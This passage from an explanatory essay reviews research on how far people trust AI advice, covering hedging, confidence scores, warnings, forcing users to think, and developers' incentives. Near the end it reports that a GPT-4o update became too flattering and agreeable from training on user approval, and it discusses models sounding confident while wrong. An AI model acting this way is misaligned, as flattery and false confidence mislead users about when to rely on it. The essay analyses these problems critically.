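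This result more likely reflects the quality of the arguments than a preference for machines over people. The researchers called both kinds of adviser "an advisor", and participants who had talked to a human guessed that it was an AI 53% of the time. The language model's messages were about four times as long as people's, and when it argued for a true answer it made false statements in 4.8% of conversations, compared with 35% for people. One human adviser supported a correct answer by claiming that Mount Everest is less than a mile high, and someone who hears that may give the adviser little credit for being right.

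People relied heavily on the language model from the start. In the first conversation, they adopted its answer 83% of the time when it disagreed with them, which is not reliably different from the 90% after it had been right four times. Jones and colleagues conclude that people tend to lose trust in language models with experience. They acknowledge that the comparison is flawed, because about 80% of the language model and human answers were true in the first conversations, compared with half in the last. A fairer comparison showed a rise from 74% to 90%, but a different version of it left the rise in doubt. A good record may therefore increase trust, but not by much, because people already rely heavily on the model at the start.

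The experiments may make people look better or worse at learning than they are in ordinary use. The questions were hard, and the language models had to defend assigned answers. An ordinary chatbot would not normally be wrong four times in a row or defend an answer it could have identified as false, so its mistakes would be less frequent and therefore harder to learn from. But participants had only five short conversations in a single session, while real users may have hundreds over months. Participants also earned nothing extra for correct answers, so they may have taken less care than someone deciding whether to take a drug.

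### When experience gives little feedback

The feedback in these experiments was immediate and always correct. Jones and colleagues point out that most people who consult a chatbot get worse feedback. Financial or dietary advice may take years to prove wrong, and a job application may fail for reasons unrelated to the advice. Some historical and personal questions never get a definite answer.

Feedback can also be misleading. If the man with the cold takes the decongestant and his blood pressure rises, he probably won't feel it. He will notice that his nose is clear and conclude that the chatbot gave him good advice. After ten nights like this, he may trust it more than he did at first, without knowing how often it is right about drug interactions. The tax office may eventually tell the accountant about a mistake in a return, but by then the agent may have prepared dozens more returns. A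 programmer, by contrast, can find out in seconds that a program doesn't run. Trust in the same language model may therefore match its capability better for programming than for medical advice.

People can sometimes judge an adviser without outside feedback if they know something about the subject. Jones and colleagues describe an experiment from 2000 in which people estimated the dates of historical events and received advice. Someone who doesn't know when the US constitution was signed may still know that 1450 is far too early. In a 2021 experiment, people trusted advisers more if the advisers confidently agreed with them. Agreement helps people identify good advisers if they are usually right themselves, because a good adviser will then agree with them more often than a bad one.

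Jones and colleagues removed this source of information by choosing earlier questions that each participant had answered wrongly half the time, and having the adviser agree with half of the answers. Their results may therefore underestimate what a knowledgeable user can learn. But agreement won't help someone who knows nothing about the subject, and a chatbot that tends to agree with its users could gain their trust without being accurate.

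### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) found that people avoided a statistical model after seeing it make mistakes, even when it made better forecasts than the human alternative. In the main task, participants acted as admissions officers and forecast the class percentiles of real business students. Some first saw 15 of the model's forecasts with the true results, and others saw the results of their own forecasts, both or neither. They then chose whose forecasts would determine their pay, which was $1 for each of ten forecasts within five percentiles of the true result.

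In each of five studies by Dietvorst and colleagues, an algorithm outperformed people. But participants who had seen it perform had less confidence in it and were less likely to choose it than those who had not, even if they had seen it do better than the human. The researchers argue that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person who makes the same mistake. A driver who chooses a slow detour will probably not dwell on it, but if a navigation system chose it, he may be reluctant to use the system again.

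Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found what looks like the opposite. In one of their experiments, 202 people guessed a person's weight from a photograph, saw an estimate of 163 pounds and could then revise their guess. Some read that the estimate came from an algorithm and others that it came from other people. The researchers measured how far each person moved towards it:

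weight on advice = (final guess − first guess) / (advice − first guess)

The average was 0.45 for the algorithm and 0.30 for people. Someone who first guessed 143 pounds would therefore move to 152 if they thought the advice came from an algorithm, but only to 149 if they thought it came from people. The true weight was 164 pounds, so both groups would have done better to follow the advice more closely.

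The two sets of results largely fit together, because people in both sets of studies tended to favour the algorithm before they had seen it perform. Participants in the weight experiment had not seen the algorithm make any mistakes. Neither had some participants in the studies by Dietvorst and colleagues, and Logg and colleagues point out that those participants chose the model more often than the human.

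Logg and colleagues found that the preference for algorithms weakened when people had to choose between an algorithm's estimate and their own. People discount most advice, including advice from other people, so someone who rejects an algorithm may simply be overconfident. But overconfidence can't be the whole explanation, because Dietvorst and colleagues also found aversion to algorithms when the human forecaster was another participant. Experience of the subject may also make people harder to persuade. Professionals who regularly made forecasts gave less weight to an algorithm's advice than lay people did, and were less accurate as a result.

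High expectations could help explain why people favour algorithms at first and then abandon them. Lee and See cite 2002 work by Mary Dzindolet and colleagues, in which people who expected automation to be perfect could stop using it once they found it wasn't. People were also more likely to reject help from a machine than from a person, although they said they preferred the machine.

But disappointment alone shouldn't make anyone choose a worse forecaster. Suppose an algorithm is right 75% of the time and a person 65%. Someone who expected the algorithm to be right 95% of the time should lower his estimate to 75%, which is still better than the person. He would prefer the person only if he gave the algorithm's errors more weight than the person's. If he counted each of the algorithm's errors three times, it would score 75 / (75 + 3 × 25), or 50%, which is below the person's 65%. Lee and See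 report that a system's worst behaviour tends to determine how much people trust it, which would have a similar effect.

The kind of task probably matters too. A forecast of a student's percentile is almost always at least slightly off, so anyone who watches a model make 15 such forecasts will see many errors. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, an adviser could be exactly right four times in a row, and people who saw this continued to rely on it. However, seeing errors does not always cause aversion. Logg and colleagues mention a 1999 study in which people still preferred an expert system's advice after seeing it make mistakes.

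Recent work suggests that neither algorithm aversion nor algorithm appreciation describes people in general. *In Praise of Computation* (2025) reports that people split about equally when choosing between a human and an algorithm in various settings. Many moved towards the algorithm after learning something about it, but many others did not change their minds.

With chatbots, people may show more appreciation at first and keep it longer. Participants in the 2026 experiments relied heavily on a language model before it had a track record, and its mistakes reduced their reliance only when they were told the correct answers. Dietvorst and colleagues gave their participants the true result after every forecast, which few chatbot users get. Aversion may therefore be more common among people who can see a chatbot's errors, such as programmers, than among people who ask about drug interactions,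 even if the chatbot makes more errors about drugs.

People may also reject an algorithm for reasons unrelated to its accuracy. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) found that people would use an imperfect algorithm if they could modify its forecasts, even slightly. A slight change can't remove most of the errors, so some of these people probably cared more about having a say in the forecast than about improving it.

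## Ways to bring perceived credibility closer to competence

Many chatbot users get too little feedback to learn from experience which answers to believe. Designers can help by changing what users see, but the same methods can make a system look better than it is. Lee and See therefore advise designers to aim for appropriate trust rather than greater trust. By that standard, a change that reduces trust is an improvement if people trusted the system too much before.

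Lee and See distinguish trustworthy automation, which performs well, from trustable automation, which people can easily trust to the right degree. The two can conflict, because the algorithms that perform best are sometimes very hard to understand. They suggest that a simpler, less capable system may then be the better choice.

Suppose a user gets 70% of her tasks right alone. System A gets 90% right, but she can't tell where its mistakes will fall, so she does best by following it every time. System B gets 85% right. It is always right on four-fifths of the tasks and right a quarter of the time on the other fifth, which she can recognise. If she does that fifth herself and follows B on the rest, she gets 80 + 0.7 × 20 = 94 out of 100 right. B is less trustworthy than A, but she gets better results with it because she knows when not to use it.

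Lee and See recommend showing users how a system has performed, how its performance depends on the situation, and how it works. This is easier with a pump controller than with a language model, which may get one question right and an almost identical one wrong. Much of the research on language models has instead studied the effects of answers that express doubt, warnings in the interface, and requiring users to think before accepting an answer.

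### Expressing uncertainty

*I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which 404 people answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Most of them saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was right half the time. Some participants saw a first-person hedge in half of the answers, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems…", while others saw an impersonal one, such as "There is uncertainty, but it seems…". Everyone could also look things up elsewhere.

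People who saw first-person hedges were less confident in the system, agreed with it less often and got more questions right than people who saw no hedges. A follow-up analysis attributed the improvement to less overreliance on wrong answers, though some overreliance remained. Impersonal hedges had similar but weaker effects, which were not statistically significant.

The hedges helped even though the researchers had assigned them at random, so a hedged answer was no more likely to be wrong than any other. This is probably because the system was no better than a coin toss, so anything that sent people to another source was useful. With a good system, random hedges would do harm. Suppose a system is right 90% of the time and hedges on 20 of every 100 answers. Whenever it hedges, the user looks elsewhere and finds the right answer 70% of the time. The table shows how her results depend on how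 many of its ten mistakes the system hedges.

| Mistakes among the 20 hedged answers | Hedged answers that are right | Her total right out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (hedges at random) | 90% | 86 |
| 5 | 75% | 89 |
| 8 | 60% | 92 |

If she ignored the hedges, she would get 90 right. In the middle row, hedged answers are right less often than the others (75% compared with 94%), but she still does worse by acting on the hedges. A hedge helps her only if hedged answers are right less often than her alternative. The man with the cold can't look elsewhere at night, but he loses little by skipping the tablet, so he should act on a much milder hedge than she should.

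Confidence scores can lead people to trust an AI too much or too little. *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which 126 people identified cities from photographs. Participants chose one of three cities, saw an AI's suggestion with a confidence score, and then made a final choice. The AI was right 70% of the time for everyone, but its average confidence score differed between groups.

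| Average confidence score | Advice adopted | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40.5% | 6.5 points |
| 70% | 57.0% | 11.9 points |
| 80% | 69.6% | 7.2 points |

People accepted more wrong advice when the AI's confidence scores were too high and rejected more correct advice when the scores were too low. An error of ten points in either direction removed around two-fifths of the benefit of having the AI. Just over a quarter of the people who saw miscalibrated scores recognised that they were miscalibrated. The three groups reported similar trust in the AI, although they relied on it to very different degrees.

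In a second experiment, Li and colleagues told another 126 people whether the AI was overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated, and gave them feedback on its accuracy during practice. About three-quarters of those with a miscalibrated AI now recognised the problem. They accepted wrong advice from the overconfident AI less often, but they also rejected its correct advice more often, and their results did not improve significantly.

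When people were told that an AI's confidence scores were wrong, they trusted its predictions less, even though the predictions were as good as before. For the overconfident AI, the average trust rating fell from 5.2 to 4.4. Someone who knows that the scores run ten points too high can subtract ten, but people seem to have treated a bad confidence score as a sign of bad answers. Correcting the scores before showing them is therefore probably better than telling users that the scores are wrong.

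Verbal confidence is harder to correct because small changes in wording can greatly affect how much people rely on an answer. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people relied on answers that began with different phrases. The rate was 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's", 68% for "I'm fairly sure it's" and 92% for "I'm quite sure it's". The published rates are multiples of 4%, which suggests that only about 25 people judged each phrase, so the exact gaps are uncertain. Still, a developer who changed the adverb a model uses most could change how much people rely on it without making it more accurate.

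Percentages avoid this problem, but people interpret them differently. For *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight AI users about confidence indicators. Some took a percentage to be the chance that the answer was right. Others thought it was the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One believed that high confidence meant the system had already double-checked the answer, so she wouldn't need to. Several switched between meanings during the interview.

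Warren and colleagues showed each of 5,151 people a screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about a house plant, a physics problem or the dose of labetalol, a drug for high blood pressure. Some of the answers were wrong, including one that gave a starting dose five times too high. Some participants also saw an indicator of the chatbot's confidence. Those shown high confidence rated the answer's accuracy at 3.77 out of 5 on average, and those shown low confidence rated it at 3.62. The difference is smaller than one might expect, since one version of the low indicator gave the chatbot's confidence as only 30%.

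These effects are much smaller than the effects of wording in the trivia games, probably because people could see the whole answer. The study also measured opinions, not reliance. Differences between the types of indicator disappeared once participants learned whether the answer was right, but this finding hardly applies to ordinary use, because people who need a confidence label, like the man with the cold, have to decide without knowing whether the answer is right.

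### What developers ask of their models

Companies can try to train language models to express uncertainty accurately. OpenAI's public Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave, and in October 2026 OpenAI reorganised it around five values. One is honesty and transparency, which includes being truthful about the model's uncertainty, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

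The first version of the Spec, from May 2024, gave a more specific rule of thumb. It ranked a confident right answer as the best outcome, followed by a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and finally a confident wrong answer. This ranking is sensible, but it doesn't determine when a model should hedge. Suppose the five outcomes are worth 3, 2, 0, −2 and −6 points, and the model's chance of being right is *p*. The expected scores are:

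- answering confidently: 3*p* − 6(1 − *p*) = 9*p* − 6
- hedging: 2*p* − 2(1 − *p*) = 4*p* − 2
- not answering: 0

The model should answer confidently if *p*, its chance of being right, is above 80%, hedge if it is between 50% and 80%, and decline if it is lower. If a confident wrong answer loses 3 points instead of 6, the outcomes keep the same ranking, but hedging is never the best choice, so the model should sound confident whenever it is more likely right than wrong. How bad a developer considers confident mistakes therefore matters as much as how it ranks the outcomes.

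Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, calls for calibrated uncertainty. Claude should acknowledge when it doesn't know something and convey neither more nor less confidence than it has. This rules out excessive hedging as well as bluster, which fits the finding by Li and colleagues that understated confidence also does harm. But a model can follow this rule and still mislead people if it is confident and wrong, so its internal confidence has to be accurate too.

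Neither document is evidence of how the models behave. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) points out that OpenAI acknowledges its deployed models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". The 2026 revision also removed most of the detailed rules on style and gave users' preferences more influence. If users prefer a model that sounds sure, following their preferences could be in some tension with being honest about uncertainty. A commentator who compared the two versions judges them similar in philosophy and practice (Mowshowitz, *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, 2026), so the revision alone may not change much.

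### Warnings and highlights

A general disclaimer, such as "ChatGPT can make mistakes", is easy to add to any chatbot. In their review, Blanchard and colleagues found that such warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects of the methods they examined. In one study, medical students who saw this warning took ChatGPT's diagnostic advice about as much as students who didn't. In another, measures that included a general disclaimer made people more sceptical of AI overall but did not reduce the influence of particular false claims.

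A disclaimer that appears under every answer can't help users tell right answers from wrong ones, because its likelihood ratio in Bayes' rule is 1. It could correct an exaggerated opinion of the system as a whole, but regular users have seen it so often that they may no longer read it.

More specific information seems to work better. Blanchard and colleagues describe research in which people who were told where an AI system tended to fail became better at detecting errors and relied on the system more appropriately in all three subject areas tested. Lee and See report a similar benefit from teaching air traffic controllers how the reliability of their decision aids varied with the situation. Both methods require someone to find the system's weaknesses first, and the descriptions may become outdated when its developer updates the model.

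Highlighting can direct attention to particular parts of an answer. Lee and See cite a 1996 experiment that used brightness to show how reliable different sources of information were, and people gave more weight to the reliable ones. Warren and colleagues cite research in which highlighting the uncertain parts of a language model's output reduced overreliance but also made people more likely to reject correct answers.

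Jessica Bo and colleagues compared three such methods in a randomised experiment with 400 people, who answered law school admission questions and made numerical estimates with a language model's advice. The methods were a disclaimer, highlighting of uncertain text, and an "implicit answer", which gave the reasoning but left people to work out which answer it supported. The methods reduced overreliance but generally did not make reliance more appropriate, because people also turned down good advice. In some cases, people became more confident after wrongly accepting or rejecting advice.

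An interface could instead show a cue only when the user is likely to make a mistake. In the earlier example, the system made ten mistakes in 100 answers, and eight of them were among the 20 answers it hedged on. At two minutes per answer, checking all 100 takes 200 minutes, or 20 minutes per mistake found. Checking only the 20 hedged answers takes 40 minutes, or five minutes per mistake found, but misses two mistakes. If the cues appeared at random, those 40 minutes would find only two mistakes on average, or one every 20 minutes, the same rate as checking everything.

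In 2020, Kazuo Okamura and Seiji Yamada tested software that showed people a cue only when they seemed to be trusting a system too much or too little. In their experiment, 116 people looked for potholes with a simulated drone whose automatic inspection was less reliable in some weather. The software judged their trust by monitoring when they relied on the drone. Simple cues helped people who had been trusting it too much. The software could recognise overtrust because the researchers controlled how reliable the drone was. A chatbot would need a good estimate of its own accuracy on each question, and with that estimate it could often just express more doubt.

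### Making people think or check

Another approach is to make it harder to accept an answer without thinking. In 2021, Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested what they called cognitive forcing. Participants got advice from an AI on choosing healthier ingredients for meals. Some had to make their own choice before seeing the advice, some had to wait for it, and others saw it only if they asked.

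Cognitive forcing methods reduced overreliance more than explanations did. But people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most, and the benefit was greater for people who enjoy thinking hard. These methods may therefore be least effective for people least inclined to check. They could also cause underreliance, since someone who has committed to an answer may be reluctant to give it up. The extra effort is wasted when the AI is right and the user would have followed it anyway, so it makes more sense for checking a drug interaction than for choosing a dinner recipe.

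An interface can help people notice automation failures by having them do a task themselves occasionally, without slowing them down on every task. In a flight simulation that Lee and See describe, software monitored the engines while participants did other work. Participants who had to take over the monitoring for ten minutes were substantially better at noticing failures after the automation resumed. An accountant who uses an AI agent could similarly prepare an occasional tax return herself, which would also keep her able to judge the agent's drafts.

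Expressions of uncertainty can prompt people to check an AI's answers. *Keeping Agents Honest* (Asisof, Sou and Nißen, 2026) studied this in an online experiment with 196 people and a field study with 145. The paper reports positive effects on people's experience, so a prompt to verify need not annoy users the way cognitive forcing does. People who checked an answer by reading the agent's explanation reported lower trust and reliance than those who checked its sources. But they found the process more seamless, presumably because they didn't have to leave the conversation.

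This may not conflict with the earlier finding that explanations make people rely more on answers, including wrong ones, because people may read an explanation differently once the agent has told them it isn't sure. They may also notice that a source can confirm the answer, while an explanation from the same model can't. Lower trust isn't necessarily better, because if the answer was right, the people who checked the source and trusted it were better off. People who prefer to check sources may also differ in other ways, such as how much they know about the subject, and Asisof and colleagues stress that basic expertise helps people verify answers efficiently.

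Designers can also make checking easier. Warren and colleagues surveyed 1,000 American AI users and found that most verified answers at least sometimes, mainly by searching elsewhere or looking at sources. They cite research in which people engaged more with evidence that opened inside the page than with links to other sites. When checking is quicker, it is worth doing even when less is at stake. Unlike a warning, easier checking doesn't make people doubt correct answers for no reason.

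### Whether people and AI do better together

Lee and See claim that appropriate trust can make a person and an automated system perform better together than either would alone. In the first example, the user and system B together got 94 answers right, compared with 85 for the system alone and 70 for the user alone. The broadest test of real pairs is the 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues mentioned earlier, which covered 106 experiments. On average, the pairs performed about a quarter of a standard deviation worse than the person or the system alone, whichever was better.

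This shows that pairing people with AI doesn't produce the benefit by itself. It doesn't refute Lee and See, who say only that the pair can do better, and only with appropriate trust. Most of the experiments didn't try to ensure appropriate trust. Pairs tended to lose on decision-making tasks and did significantly better on content-creation tasks. They also gained when the person was better than the AI and lost when the AI was better.

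A simple example explains the last result. Suppose a person is right on 70% of two-choice questions, and her mistakes are unrelated to the AI's. If the AI is right 75% of the time, then out of 100 questions there are on average 22.5 where only the AI is right and 17.5 where only she is. To improve on the AI, she has to be at least 1.3 times as likely to overrule it when it is wrong as when it is right. If the AI is right 97% of the time, the averages are 29.1 and 2.1, so she has to be about 14 times as likely. Even perfect judgement would then add only 2.1 right answers, compared with 17.5 for the weaker AI.

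As AI systems improve, users who only choose between two answers need increasingly good cues to add anything to the AI's answers. Users can contribute more when they supply facts the AI doesn't have, or improve a draft instead of accepting or rejecting it.

In recent experiments, people using AI have done both better and worse than the AI alone. In the law school admission experiment by Cohen and colleagues, people who saw the AI's explanations did better than the AI alone. But Blanchard and colleagues describe a study in which members of the public used leading language models to work out what was wrong in ten medical scenarios and what to do. They did worse than the models alone, and no better than people who used their usual sources. Much of the models' medical knowledge was lost in the conversations. Better expressions of uncertainty wouldn't necessarily fix this, because a user may leave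 out a symptom or misunderstand a correct answer.

### What developers gain from seeming credible

Several of these methods work by making a system less impressive, so its maker may have a reason not to use them. In the trivia game, players were much less willing to work again with the agent that expressed less confidence. Participants in the cognitive forcing experiment disliked the most effective designs. Blanchard and colleagues also mention an experiment in which people were more satisfied with a language model than with ordinary search even when it led them to less accurate decisions, so a company that judged the model by user satisfaction would have kept it as it was.

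In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it had made the model too flattering and agreeable. The company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback from users. This is some evidence that training on users' approval can affect real products. The problem in this case was excessive agreement, but such training could also encourage false confidence.

Developers reply that they don't want this kind of approval. The new Model Spec, in a passage Mowshowitz quotes, criticises a model that "optimizes for immediate approval". In its constitution, Anthropic asks Claude not to encourage people to rely on it when this isn't in their real interest. Developers have also supported research that could make their products look less capable. Four of the five researchers in the hedging study by Kim and colleagues worked at Microsoft, and the fifth did most of her work on it as an intern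 there.

A developer can also lose users by overstating its model's competence. One person Warren and colleagues interviewed said he would "probably not use AI again" if a chatbot were highly confident and wrong. In their experiment, once participants learned whether the answer was right, average trust fell by 0.57 points among those who had seen a high-confidence indicator and 0.41 among those who had seen a low one. The difference is small and depends on users finding out whether the answer was right. A developer therefore has the least commercial reason to be honest about uncertainty where mistakes are hardest to notice, as with the man's question about his decongestant.

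Publishing test results could give developers a better reason to calibrate their models. A company could report how often its model's answers are right when they are worded as certain and when they are worded as unsure, with separate figures for subjects such as medicine and tax. An outside tester could repeat the measurement. A company with an overconfident model could not honestly match the figures of a company with a well-calibrated one, so the figures would meet Spence's condition, which a confident tone does not.
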